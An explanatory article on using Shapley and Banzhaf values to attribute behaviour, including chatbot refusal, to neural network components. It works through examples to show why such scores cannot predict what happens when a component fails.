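# When Shapley and Banzhaf scores for the parts of a neural network mislead safety judgments

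## What are Shapley and Banzhaf scores for the parts of a neural network?

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are two rules from cooperative game theory for dividing credit for a joint result among the participants. Lloyd Shapley published the first in 1953. The second is named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer who worked on measuring voting power in the 1960s. In machine learning, they are mostly used to divide credit for a prediction among a model's input features, such as a loan applicant's age and income. A smaller body of work applies them to the model's own parts, such as neurons, filters or attention heads. Researchers switch off many different combinations of these parts, record how the model behaves each time, and average the changes into one score per part.

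These scores matter for safety because developers want to know which parts of a model produce a safety behaviour. If a few attention heads produced most of a chatbot's refusals of dangerous requests, a developer could check that later training had left those heads intact, and an attacker would know which ones to disable.

### Components, ablation and the refusal margin

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process it at each position. A *component* is any part that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a filter in an image network, a whole layer, or a single connection between two parts. A *circuit* is a set of components and their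 connections that researchers believe carries out one behaviour.

*Ablation* means switching a component off by overwriting its output while the model runs, so that everything downstream computes with the new value. That value is the *baseline*, and a different baseline can produce a different score. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which brought the Shapley value to large image networks, replaces a filter's output with its average over a set of validation images. The filter then carries no information about the current image, but later layers still receive numbers of roughly the usual size. The method does not retrain the network after an ablation, because even light retraining for every combination of filters would take too much computation. A score therefore describes how the trained network performs when a component is removed, which may differ from how well the network could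 have learned to perform without it.

The experimenter also needs something to measure. At each step a language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called its logit. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely to come next. The *refusal margin* is how much higher the model scores words that begin a refusal than words that begin compliance. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) measures it at the last position of the prompt, using a list of up to 40 refusal openings, such as "Unfortunately", and another of up to 40 compliance openings, such as "Sure". The paper's algorithm subtracts the average logit of the compliance tokens from the average logit of the refusal tokens, but its text defines the margin by the highest logit on each side.

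A margin of this kind takes little compute and changes smoothly, but it measures only the opening of a reply, so it tracks refusal loosely. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a related measure, the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct starts its answer with "I can't". That proxy accounts for about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labelled replies, but given a refused prompt and an answered one, it ranks the two correctly only about 76% of the time.

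### Components as players

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a *value function* v, which assigns a number to each *coalition*. A coalition is any group of players, including the empty group and the full set. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives an example in which some players own a left glove and others a right glove. A pair sells for one dollar and a single glove for nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, the Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove 2/3 of the dollar and each owner of a right glove 1/6. Pure competition would push the price of a right glove to zero, because either right-glove owner could leave without reducing the total. The Shapley value still credits both because each raises the value of some coalitions by joining them.

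Ghorbani and Zou apply this directly to networks. The players are components, a coalition S is the set of components that stay active while the experimenter ablates all the others, and v(S) is the network's behaviour in that state. They treat v as a black box, so it can be accuracy, loss, or the gap in accuracy between two groups of people. It can also be a refusal margin. The *marginal contribution* of component i to a coalition S is the change in v when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

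*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) defines a game of this kind with three players inside a single attention head. The players are the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which carry the information it copies. When a player is absent, the head uses that player's activations from a different, "corrupted" prompt. Three players make eight coalitions, few enough to run them all. Ghorbani and Zou count 17,216 filters in the image network Inception-v3, which make 2^17,216 coalitions, so for whole networks researchers estimate the scores from a sample.

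### The two formulas

The Shapley value of component i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

and its Banzhaf value is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The brackets hold the same marginal contributions in both. Only the weights differ.

The Shapley value of component i is its average marginal contribution when every component starts ablated and the components are switched on one at a time. The contribution is measured when i is switched on, and the average is over all n! orders. Component i is equally likely to hold any position in the order, so every coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n, and the coalitions of one size share that weight equally.

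The Banzhaf score is the average amount that component i adds when a fair coin toss decides whether each of the other components is active or ablated. Every *coalition* therefore gets the same weight. Both rules have a long history in voting, and *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* contrasts them by what they count. The Banzhaf index counts the ways in which a voter can swing the outcome, while the Shapley-Shubik index counts the orders of support in which the voter is pivotal.

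With a hundred other components, the Shapley and Banzhaf values average over quite different networks. In the Banzhaf value, a coin toss determines whether each other component is active. This leaves between 40 and 60 of the hundred active about 96% of the time, so the value mostly describes a half-ablated network. The Shapley value gives each coalition size equal weight, so coalitions of 5 or 95 count as much as coalitions of 50. The case closest to the model in use, with all hundred others active, gets a weight of 1/101 in the Shapley value and less than 10^-30 in the Banzhaf value. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-tossing assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. For networks the assumption isn't meant to be realistic, since chatbots aren't deployed with a random half of their heads switched off.

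### Three heads, worked in full

In a hypothetical model, three attention heads affect the refusal margin on a harmful request. Head A or head B alone produces a margin of 4, and both together also produce 4. Head C lowers the margin by 2 when at least one of A and B is active, and otherwise has no effect.

| Active heads | Refusal margin v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 4 |
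| A and C | 2 |
| B and C | 2 |
| A, B and C | 2 |

Real models have heads like Head C. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models strongly suppress refusal, and named them Refusal Suppression Heads. It located them by probing, which infers from a head's activations whether it promotes or suppresses refusal, rather than by computing a game-theoretic score.

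For the Shapley values, we switch the heads on in each of the six possible orders and write down what each head adds when its turn comes.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | −8 |
| Shapley value (total ÷ 6) | 5/3 | 5/3 | −4/3 |

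The formula gives the same result. Head A adds 4 to the empty coalition, 0 to B alone, 2 to C alone, and 0 to B and C together. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single head, and 1/3 for the pair, so A's value is 4/3 + 0 + 2/6 + 0 = 5/3. Head C adds 0 to the empty coalition and −2 to each of the other three, so its value is 0 − 2/6 − 2/6 − 2/3 = −4/3.

The Banzhaf values use the same four marginal contributions with a weight of 1/4 each:

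- Head A: (4 + 0 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.5
- Head B: (4 + 0 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.5
- Head C: (0 − 2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 4 = −1.5

The three Shapley values add up to 2, the margin of the intact model. The Banzhaf values add up to 1.5.

### Why these two averages

Many other weightings would also produce an average. The usual argument for Shapley's is that it alone has a certain set of properties. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, gives the standard list, and Ghorbani and Zou restate it for neurons:

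- **Null player.** A component that changes nothing in any coalition gets zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two components that add the same amount to every coalition without them get equal scores, as A and B do.
- **Additivity.** If the measured quantity is the sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores on those two.
- **Efficiency.** The scores sum to the total, v(N) − v(∅).

Because of efficiency, Shapley scores add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully ablated one. This total equals the intact network's own performance only if the ablated network's performance is zero. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) gives the example of a layer of three nodes with 90% accuracy when intact and 10% when empty, so the nodes' scores add up to 80 percentage points.

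The Banzhaf value has the first three properties but not efficiency. Unlike the Shapley value, it satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, recount the theorem that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both 2-efficiency and a slightly stronger form of the null-player property. In the example, suppose an experimenter treats A and B as a single component that is switched on and off as a unit. The pair then adds 4 when C is off and 2 when C is on, so both rules give it 3. This equals the sum of the two Banzhaf values, 1.5 + 1.5, but the two Shapley values added up to 10/3. The total Shapley credit for A and B therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts them as one component or two. Merging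 them also changes head C's score to −1 under both rules, so neither rule's scores are wholly independent of how the network is divided into components.

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves that the Banzhaf values are the least-squares solution for predicting v(S) by adding up a fixed contribution for each component. In the example, the prediction starts from the average margin over all eight coalitions, 2.25, adds half of each active head's Banzhaf value, and subtracts half of each ablated head's. This gives 2.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.75 = 3 for the intact model, where the true margin is 2, and 1.5 for the empty model, where the true margin is 0. No three fixed contributions can reproduce this table, because what A adds depends on whether B is active.

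Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, argue for Banzhaf over Shapley because a plain average change is easier to interpret than one that depends on orders of arrival. They also found that the two rules ranked features almost identically on their data. But their players were the input features of decision trees, and it would be rash to assume the same for heads or neurons. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, also writing about input features, think the debate over the rules' properties is mostly beside the point, because the properties govern how to average the table of coalition values and don't show that the table contains the right quantity. This seems correct, and it applies equally to components, since dividing a refusal margin fairly among them doesn't show that the margin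 was well chosen.

### Changing one part at a time

Most experiments on the internals of language models ablate one component in the otherwise intact model and record what happens, without averaging over coalitions. The *single-ablation effect* of component i is v(N) − v(N \ {i}), which is positive when the component supports the behaviour. Adamczewski and colleagues point out that this leave-one-out test is a special case of the Shapley calculation that keeps only the coalition of all the other components.

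In the example, ablating either A or B leaves the margin at 2, because the other takes over. Ablating C raises it to 4. The single-ablation effects of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and −2, while their Shapley values are 5/3, 5/3 and −4/3. Heads A and B are like the two right gloves. Some published safety scores are single-ablation effects, including Ships, a measure by Zhou and colleagues. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes Ships as the drop in the probability of refusing when one head is ablated, averaged over harmful prompts, with any rise counted as zero. On the margins in the table, all three heads would have a Ships score of zero.

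*Activation patching* is related to ablation but more controlled. The experimenter overwrites a component's output with the value it had on another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but inserts the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and position. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that, unlike replacing the output with zero, patching lets the experimenter choose which difference to study. For example, patching between two prompts that differ only in the landmark will not pick out the components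 that handle English grammar.

The result of patching depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda use *noising* for copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, which tests whether a component is necessary. They use *denoising* for copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, noising them one at a time finds neither, while denoising them one at a time finds both. If the behaviour needs both components, noising finds both and denoising finds neither.

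Noising one component gives exactly its single-ablation effect, with the corrupted prompt as baseline. Denoising one component only approximates the opposite extreme, v({i}) − v(∅), because the restored activation comes from a run in which every earlier component was working normally. For head A, these two extremes are 0 and 4. Shapley and Banzhaf scores both average over the two extremes and the component's effects when only some of the other components are working.

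In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether an effect measured by changing one part of a model still holds when another part changes too. Suppose an analyst finds that overwriting one head's output shifts the gap between two logits by half a point. Single patches generally cannot show whether the shift would be the same if an earlier head behaved differently, so the analyst has to intervene on both heads. Kadu et al. did this for two connected heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in a circuit that picks out the right name to finish a sentence. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. Measured effects therefore sometimes carry over nearly unchanged, but they do not in the three-head model, where ablating A causes no loss while B is active and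 a loss of 2 once B is gone.

### What a safety judgment is

A safety judgment here is a claim about a model's behaviour that somebody could act on, such as "this head is responsible for refusal" or "removing these neurons makes the model safe". *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) makes the first kind of judgment. It concludes that certain heads "actively support refusal behaviors" after finding that removing them reduced refusal more than removing random heads did. Ghorbani and Zou come close to the second kind when they present removing a few high-scoring filters as a quick way to repair a biased or vulnerable image network.

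Calling a head "responsible" for refusal can mean that refusal drops without the head, that the head can produce refusal by itself, or that the head contributes a large share on average. For head A, the first claim is false, the second is true, and the third is true under both scores. Eswar and colleagues, who test gradient and relevance scores rather than Shapley or Banzhaf values, show that zeroing certain rows of weights is sufficient to install refusal. They explicitly do not claim that those rows are necessary, since largely different sets of rows had the same effect.

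A judgment about removal is more definite because it refers to particular rows of the table. "Removing C makes the model refuse more firmly" compares the margin of 2 with all three heads active to the margin of 4 with only A and B active, and it is true for this one request. It doesn't establish that the model is safe, because that also depends on other requests and on whole replies, which the table doesn't cover. "Removing A and B disables refusal" refers to the row in which only C is active, where the margin is 0 and the model leans neither way. Subtracting A's and B's Shapley values from the intact margin would instead give 2 − 10/3, or −4/3, and wrongly predict that the model leans towards compliance.

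## What have these scores been used to find and repair?

Researchers have used Shapley scores mainly for pruning, which means shrinking a trained network by deleting parts it can do without. They have less often used the scores to repair a fault or to work out what a part does. In *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018) pruned a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its 40 hidden neurons were the players and its accuracy was the value function. They repeatedly removed the neurons with the lowest Shapley values and briefly retrained the network. On average, one version of the method got down to about eight neurons before accuracy fell below 90%. But while more than twelve neurons remained, removing neurons at random worked about as well. Stier and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons took over from the deleted ones, so the ranking only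 mattered once the network had little spare capacity.

Later papers disagree about using Shapley values for pruning. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) found that pruning by Shapley value does less initial harm and preserves performance better. *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* argues that Shapley values systematically overrate redundant parameters. A and B in the three-head example are redundant parts with high scores.

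### Neuron Shapley

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou used the scores for more than pruning. They first scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a 1,000-category photograph classifier, using accuracy as the value function. They used 25,000 images for scoring and another 25,000 for testing.

Most filters scored close to zero, and a few scored much higher. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

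These tests removed the top filters together and used new images, so they are good evidence that those filters matter as a group. They don't show that every filter in the group matters, or that the third-ranked filter matters more than the eighth. The result also depends on how the network was trained. Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller network twice, once with dropout, which randomly switches filters off during training and so encourages redundancy. The dropout version had filter scores closer to zero and performed better after losing its top filters, though removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

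They also looked for filters that matter for just one category. The value function was the share of that category's images that the network recognised. For carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recognition of the category and left overall accuracy intact. Overall accuracy held up partly because they had first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to it. One critical filter for zebras responds to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include them.

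### Repairing bias and vulnerability to attack

For the fairness experiment, the players were the 2,976 filters of SqueezeNet, a smaller image network that Ghorbani and Zou had trained to classify faces as male or female. It was 98% accurate on photographs of celebrities. On a second set of faces, with equal numbers of Black and white women and men, it was only 54.7% accurate for Black women. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on half of this second set as the value function and kept the other half for testing. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy for Black women to 81.9% and average accuracy on the whole set from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly.

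The repair was substantial and needed no retraining. But the test images came from the same collection as the scoring images, so the experiment doesn't show that the edited network would be fairer on photographs from other collections.

The other repair concerned adversarial attacks, which alter an image in ways people can't see so that a network misclassifies it. Ghorbani and Zou attacked Inception-v3 to make it assign each image to a randomly chosen category. Their value function was the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images, so a high score meant a filter helped the attack more than it helped ordinary classification. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%.

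Ghorbani and Zou say that this is not an effective defence. The edited network is still vulnerable to an attacker who knows which filters are missing and designs a new attack. Removing the filters did weaken attacks that Ghorbani and Zou had built using other networks, whose success rates fell by 37% on average. The 16 filters were therefore necessary for particular attacks to succeed, but this does not show that they cause the network's vulnerability. A developer who took the 0.1% as a measure of security would be badly wrong.

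### Comparisons with other scores

Ghorbani and Zou compared their scores with neuron conductance, which uses gradients, rather than switching neurons off, to estimate how much of an input's influence on the output flows through each neuron.

| Test | Shapley value | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
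| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Average accuracy on the second set of faces after repair | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after stopping the attack | 67% | 53.2% |

The smaller gain on faces also required removing 105 filters, many more than the Shapley repair needed. The two methods took similar amounts of time to score Inception-v3 on a cluster of 100 machines, 21 hours for Shapley values and 19 for conductance.

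They also ranked filters by the effect of removing each one alone, by the size of their weights and by the strength of their responses. In the experiments on single categories, removing filters in order of Shapley value generally destroyed recognition most effectively.

All of these comparisons remove many filters at once, which favours a score that averages over partly ablated networks. The results are a good reason to prefer Shapley values when choosing a group of filters to remove, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when one filter fails on its own.

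### Attention heads and experts

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, studied grammar in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 144 attention heads each. They took their procedure from Shapley Head Pruning, a 2023 method for removing heads that harm multilingual models. The players were the heads, and the value function was accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, such as one that correctly uses "themselves" and one that wrongly uses "herself". They scored the heads separately for 67 grammatical constructions, then grouped the constructions that relied on similar heads.

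Six of the ten groups were similar in both models, and several matched categories that linguists already use. To test the groups in BERT, Fekete and Bjerva removed the top 10 heads for one construction and measured accuracy on the others. If the constructions in a group rely on the same heads, accuracy should fall more for them than for constructions outside the group. The difference was significant in three of the six groups tested. Only two of 125 random groups showed a significant difference, so the three results are unlikely to be due to chance. For the other three groups, the test did not confirm the grouping suggested by the scores. Fekete and Bjerva also warn that they removed heads by setting them to zero, a value the model doesn't normally encounter, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the zeros rather than the loss of the heads.

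In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which other researchers had applied to biological neural networks. The largest model they studied was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and the model uses two of the eight for each token. They treated the 256 experts as the players and used performance on nine tasks in arithmetic, language identification and naming capital cities as the value function. Sampling 1,000 orderings of the experts took just under nine days on one GPU.

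One expert in an early layer scored highly in every domain. Removing it alone lowered average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. In this case, the effect of directly removing a single component agreed with its score.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the experts' arithmetic scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring ones, more than a quarter of the total, lowered it by only 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert. The effects of removal followed the ranking less closely at the bottom, where accuracy rose slightly without the lowest-scoring expert but fell by an average of 4% without the lowest five.

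The experiment computed the scores on one set of problems and tested the removals on another, so it is unusually good evidence that a Shapley ranking can carry over to a related task. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had also removed parts at random, rather than only comparing the highest-ranked parts with the lowest-ranked ones.

The same researchers found that the effect of removing the highest-scoring neurons depends on how the network was trained. In digit-recognition networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights. Networks trained without that penalty distributed the computation across more neurons, and their accuracy was still 50% after the removal.

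They also studied a network that generates faces, giving each of its 1,987 filters a separate Shapley value for every pixel. They grouped filters that affected the same features and removed whole groups. Removing the filters for brown hair made the network produce blond people, and removing those for teeth made it produce smiles with closed lips. The faces stopped looking realistic only when they removed the groups for both teeth and eyes, which left a dark patch where the eyes should be. Removing a component that produces one behaviour can therefore leave a different, equally fluent behaviour in its place, which a test for the first behaviour alone would miss.

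### Dividing credit inside an attention head

The three-player game in *Circuit Fingerprints* splits a head's credit among its queries, keys and values. It scores each coalition by how closely the head's output aligns with the direction in the model's internal space that separates two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", rather than by the model's behaviour. The Shapley values then determine how much of the head's importance passes back to the earlier components that feed each of the three.

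For the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, the results fit earlier findings. Queries get most of the credit in heads that copy the correct name to the output, and keys get most of it in heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. On this task, the researchers' circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour with an error of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for two gradient-based methods, where zero is a perfect match. This tests the whole circuit, and the Shapley split is only one ingredient. The researchers did not remove queries, keys or values separately to see whether behaviour changes as the split predicts.

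*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes approximate Shapley values for attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama without ablating any of them. It uses the entropy of the positions each head attends to, which measures how varied the head's attention is. A low score may be a reasonable hint about which heads to prune, but it doesn't measure what the model would do without them.

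### Protecting filters during later training

Networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) use the scores to try to reduce this forgetting in ResNet-18, an image network. After each task, they score the network's filters by their contribution to accuracy on that task, then freeze the highest-scoring ones so that later training can't change them. A developer could try to protect the components behind a chatbot's refusals in the same way.

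With ImageNet divided into 10 tasks, the method reached 41.30% accuracy, against 38.42% for the best rival that stores no old images. Elsewhere the paper gives the method's accuracy in this setting as 39.42%, which would reduce the lead to one percentage point. The lead was larger over Winning SubNetworks, another method that freezes part of the network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the method reached 79.76% and Winning SubNetworks reached 64.00% when each task could use half of the network and the network was given each image's task.

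Vahedifar and colleagues credit the Shapley ranking for the wider gap. However, Winning SubNetworks selects individual weights instead of whole filters, so the two methods differ in more than their ranking. Freezing also tests the ranking only indirectly, since the protected filters were enough to preserve a task but a different set might have preserved it too.

### Banzhaf scores for components

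Few researchers have computed Banzhaf scores for the components of a network. The main exception is *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues, 2023), in which the players are neurons and the value function is accuracy. *Game Theoretic Efficient Learning Systems*, a thesis on pruning image classifiers, uses the same family of scores. The Banzhaf value is more often used with other kinds of player, such as the tokens in *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026). Nobody seems to have used Banzhaf scores to repair biased or vulnerable networks, as researchers have done with Shapley scores.

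Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues use both the ordinary Banzhaf value and a biased version, in which each of the other neurons is active with probability d instead of 1/2. To choose d, they randomly switch off different fractions of the neurons and find where the network's predictions vary most. They take this as a sign of how small the network can be and still work. For LeNet5, a small digit-recognition network, d was 0.225, so the biased score describes what a neuron adds when, on average, fewer than a quarter of the others are active.

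In *Pruning Neural Networks Using Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), a short conference version, the same team report that their method kept more of LeNet5's accuracy than pruning by weight size, whatever the size of the pruned network. The comparison may favor the game-theoretic scores, because the 2023 paper defines the value function as accuracy on the test set, which the team also use to judge the pruned networks. It is also unclear how far the results reflect removal alone, because the conference version describes retraining networks from random weights to verify the outcome but also lists avoiding retraining as a benefit of the method.

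The ordinary Banzhaf value may be a poor fit for large networks. It mostly averages over coalitions with about half of the filters missing, and Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random broke the network. Almost every coalition would therefore be a broken network, and almost every marginal contribution would be close to zero. The Shapley value gives about a tenth of its weight to coalitions with at least 90% of the filters active, where the network works and removing a filter can make a difference. A biased Banzhaf value would concentrate on those coalitions if d, the probability of including each filter, were close to 1.

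## Can two models with the same scores behave differently when a part fails?

Two models with the same scores can behave differently when a part fails, as an example with two attention heads shows. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request when heads A and B are both active, and none otherwise. A second model refuses every harmful request when at least one head is active. The value function is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

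| Active heads | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

In the first model, head A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, and in the second model the reverse is true. Head A's Shapley value is the average of these two numbers, so it is 1/2 in both models, and so is head B's. With only two heads, the Banzhaf value averages the same numbers with the same weights, so it is also 1/2.

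Suppose that head A fails. The first model stops refusing altogether, and the second refuses exactly as before. A developer who had only the scores could not tell which would happen. More generally, if each head alone produces a share a of the refusals, each head scores (a + (1 − a))/2, which is 1/2 whatever a is. So when a head with a score of 1/2 fails, the model could lose all of its refusals, none of them, or any share in between.

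### The dual game

The two models are an instance of a general fact. The *dual* of a game v is the game

$$v^*(S)=v(N)-v(N\setminus S).$$

For a network, v*(S) is what the intact model loses when the experimenter ablates S. A high v({i}) means that component i is sufficient for the behaviour, and a high v*({i}), its single-ablation effect, means that it is necessary. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, explains the same distinction for voters, where v describes which groups can pass a proposal and v* describes which groups can block one. Abe also shows that, for groups of any size, including the two heads above, the game in which any one member suffices is the dual of the game in which all members are needed. With ten heads, each gets a Shapley value of 1/10 and a Banzhaf value of 1/512, whether refusal needs all ten or any one of them.

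A game and its dual always have the same Shapley and Banzhaf values. To see why, take a component i and a coalition S without it, and let T be all the components that are left over. Then

$$v^*(S\cup\{i\})-v^*(S)=v(N\setminus S)-v(N\setminus(S\cup\{i\}))=v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T).$$

Component i adds the same amount to S in the dual game as it adds to T in the original game, where T contains all the other components that are not in S. As S runs through all the coalitions of components other than i, so does T, so the two games contain the same marginal contributions in a different order. The Banzhaf value weights these contributions equally, so it is the same in both games. The Shapley weight of a coalition depends on how many coalitions have its size. T has n − 1 − |S| members, and there are as many coalitions of that size as of size |S|, so S and T have the same weight and the Shapley values match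 too.

The three heads from the earlier example also have a dual. In the dual, the intact model has the same refusal margin of 2, and every head has the same Shapley and Banzhaf scores. But when head A fails, the margin falls to 2 − 4 = −2 instead of staying at 2 as it does in the original model, so the dual goes from refusing to leaning towards compliance.

Abe uses this invariance as one of the axioms that single out the Shapley-Shubik index. That seems reasonable for voters, since being able to pass a measure and being able to block one are both forms of power. For a component behind a chatbot's refusals, it means that neither score shows whether the refusals would stop if the component failed or continue because another component can do the same job.

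### What n scores leave open

Duality explains only some of the cases in which different models have the same scores. Each score is a weighted sum of coalition values, so n scores place only n linear conditions on 2^n values. For the 40 neurons that Stier and colleagues pruned, there are about 1.1 trillion coalition values. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe choosing a rule such as Shapley's as choosing how to summarise all those values in a few numbers. In general, no rule makes it possible to recover the values from the summary.

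In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) compare a model that computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with one that computes x₁ + 2x₂x₃. When every input equals 1, and the inputs are independent with an average of zero, all three inputs have a Shapley value of 1 in both models. But raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's. They propose publishing a residual alongside each score. The residual measures how far a player's marginal contributions depart from those in a game without interactions, and it is zero only if the player adds the same amount to every coalition.

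A large residual is a useful warning, but its size doesn't show what kind of interaction a model has. The two-head models depart from a model without interactions by the same amount in opposite directions, so their residuals have the same length and differ only in the signs of their entries.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger result for methods whose scores add up to the total and treat additive models additively. These methods include SHAP, the most popular way of computing Shapley values for input features. Without further assumptions, nobody can use such scores to reliably beat random guessing about how a reasonably flexible model's output responds to a change in one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues warn against inferences like the one in a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that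 an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to ablation, because it assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, whereas a component in these games is only on or off. The two-head models don't depend on that assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out, and this advice does apply to ablation.

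### Which coalitions each score counts

Both scores are summaries of a single curve. Suppose that the experimenter keeps each of the other components active with probability p, independently of the rest. On average, component i then adds

$$f_i(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The formula comes from the game theorist Guillermo Owen, and *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it to compute Shapley values. The curve gives what the component adds by itself at p = 0, the Banzhaf value at p = 1/2, and the effect of ablating only that component at p = 1.

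The Shapley value is the average height of the curve from p = 0 to p = 1. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) explain this in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* by giving every component a random arrival time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If component i arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p, so i adds f_i(p) on average. Averaging f_i(p) over i's arrival time gives its Shapley value.

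For the heads in the two-head models, the curves are p and 1 − p. For head A in the three-head example, the curve is 4(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p), because A adds 4 when B and C are both off, 2 when only C is on, and nothing when B is on.

| Chance p that each other head is active | Both needed | Either suffices | Head A of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the head alone) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
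| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 1 (single-ablation effect) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all p (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5/3 |

Four fifths of head A's Shapley value comes from values of p below 1/2, where on average more than half of the other heads are off. In a deployed model, p is at or near 1. How close p must be to 1 to describe a deployed model depends on the number of components. With a hundred other components and p = 0.99, all of them are active only 37% of the time, so the curve at that point still includes many cases where two or more components have failed.

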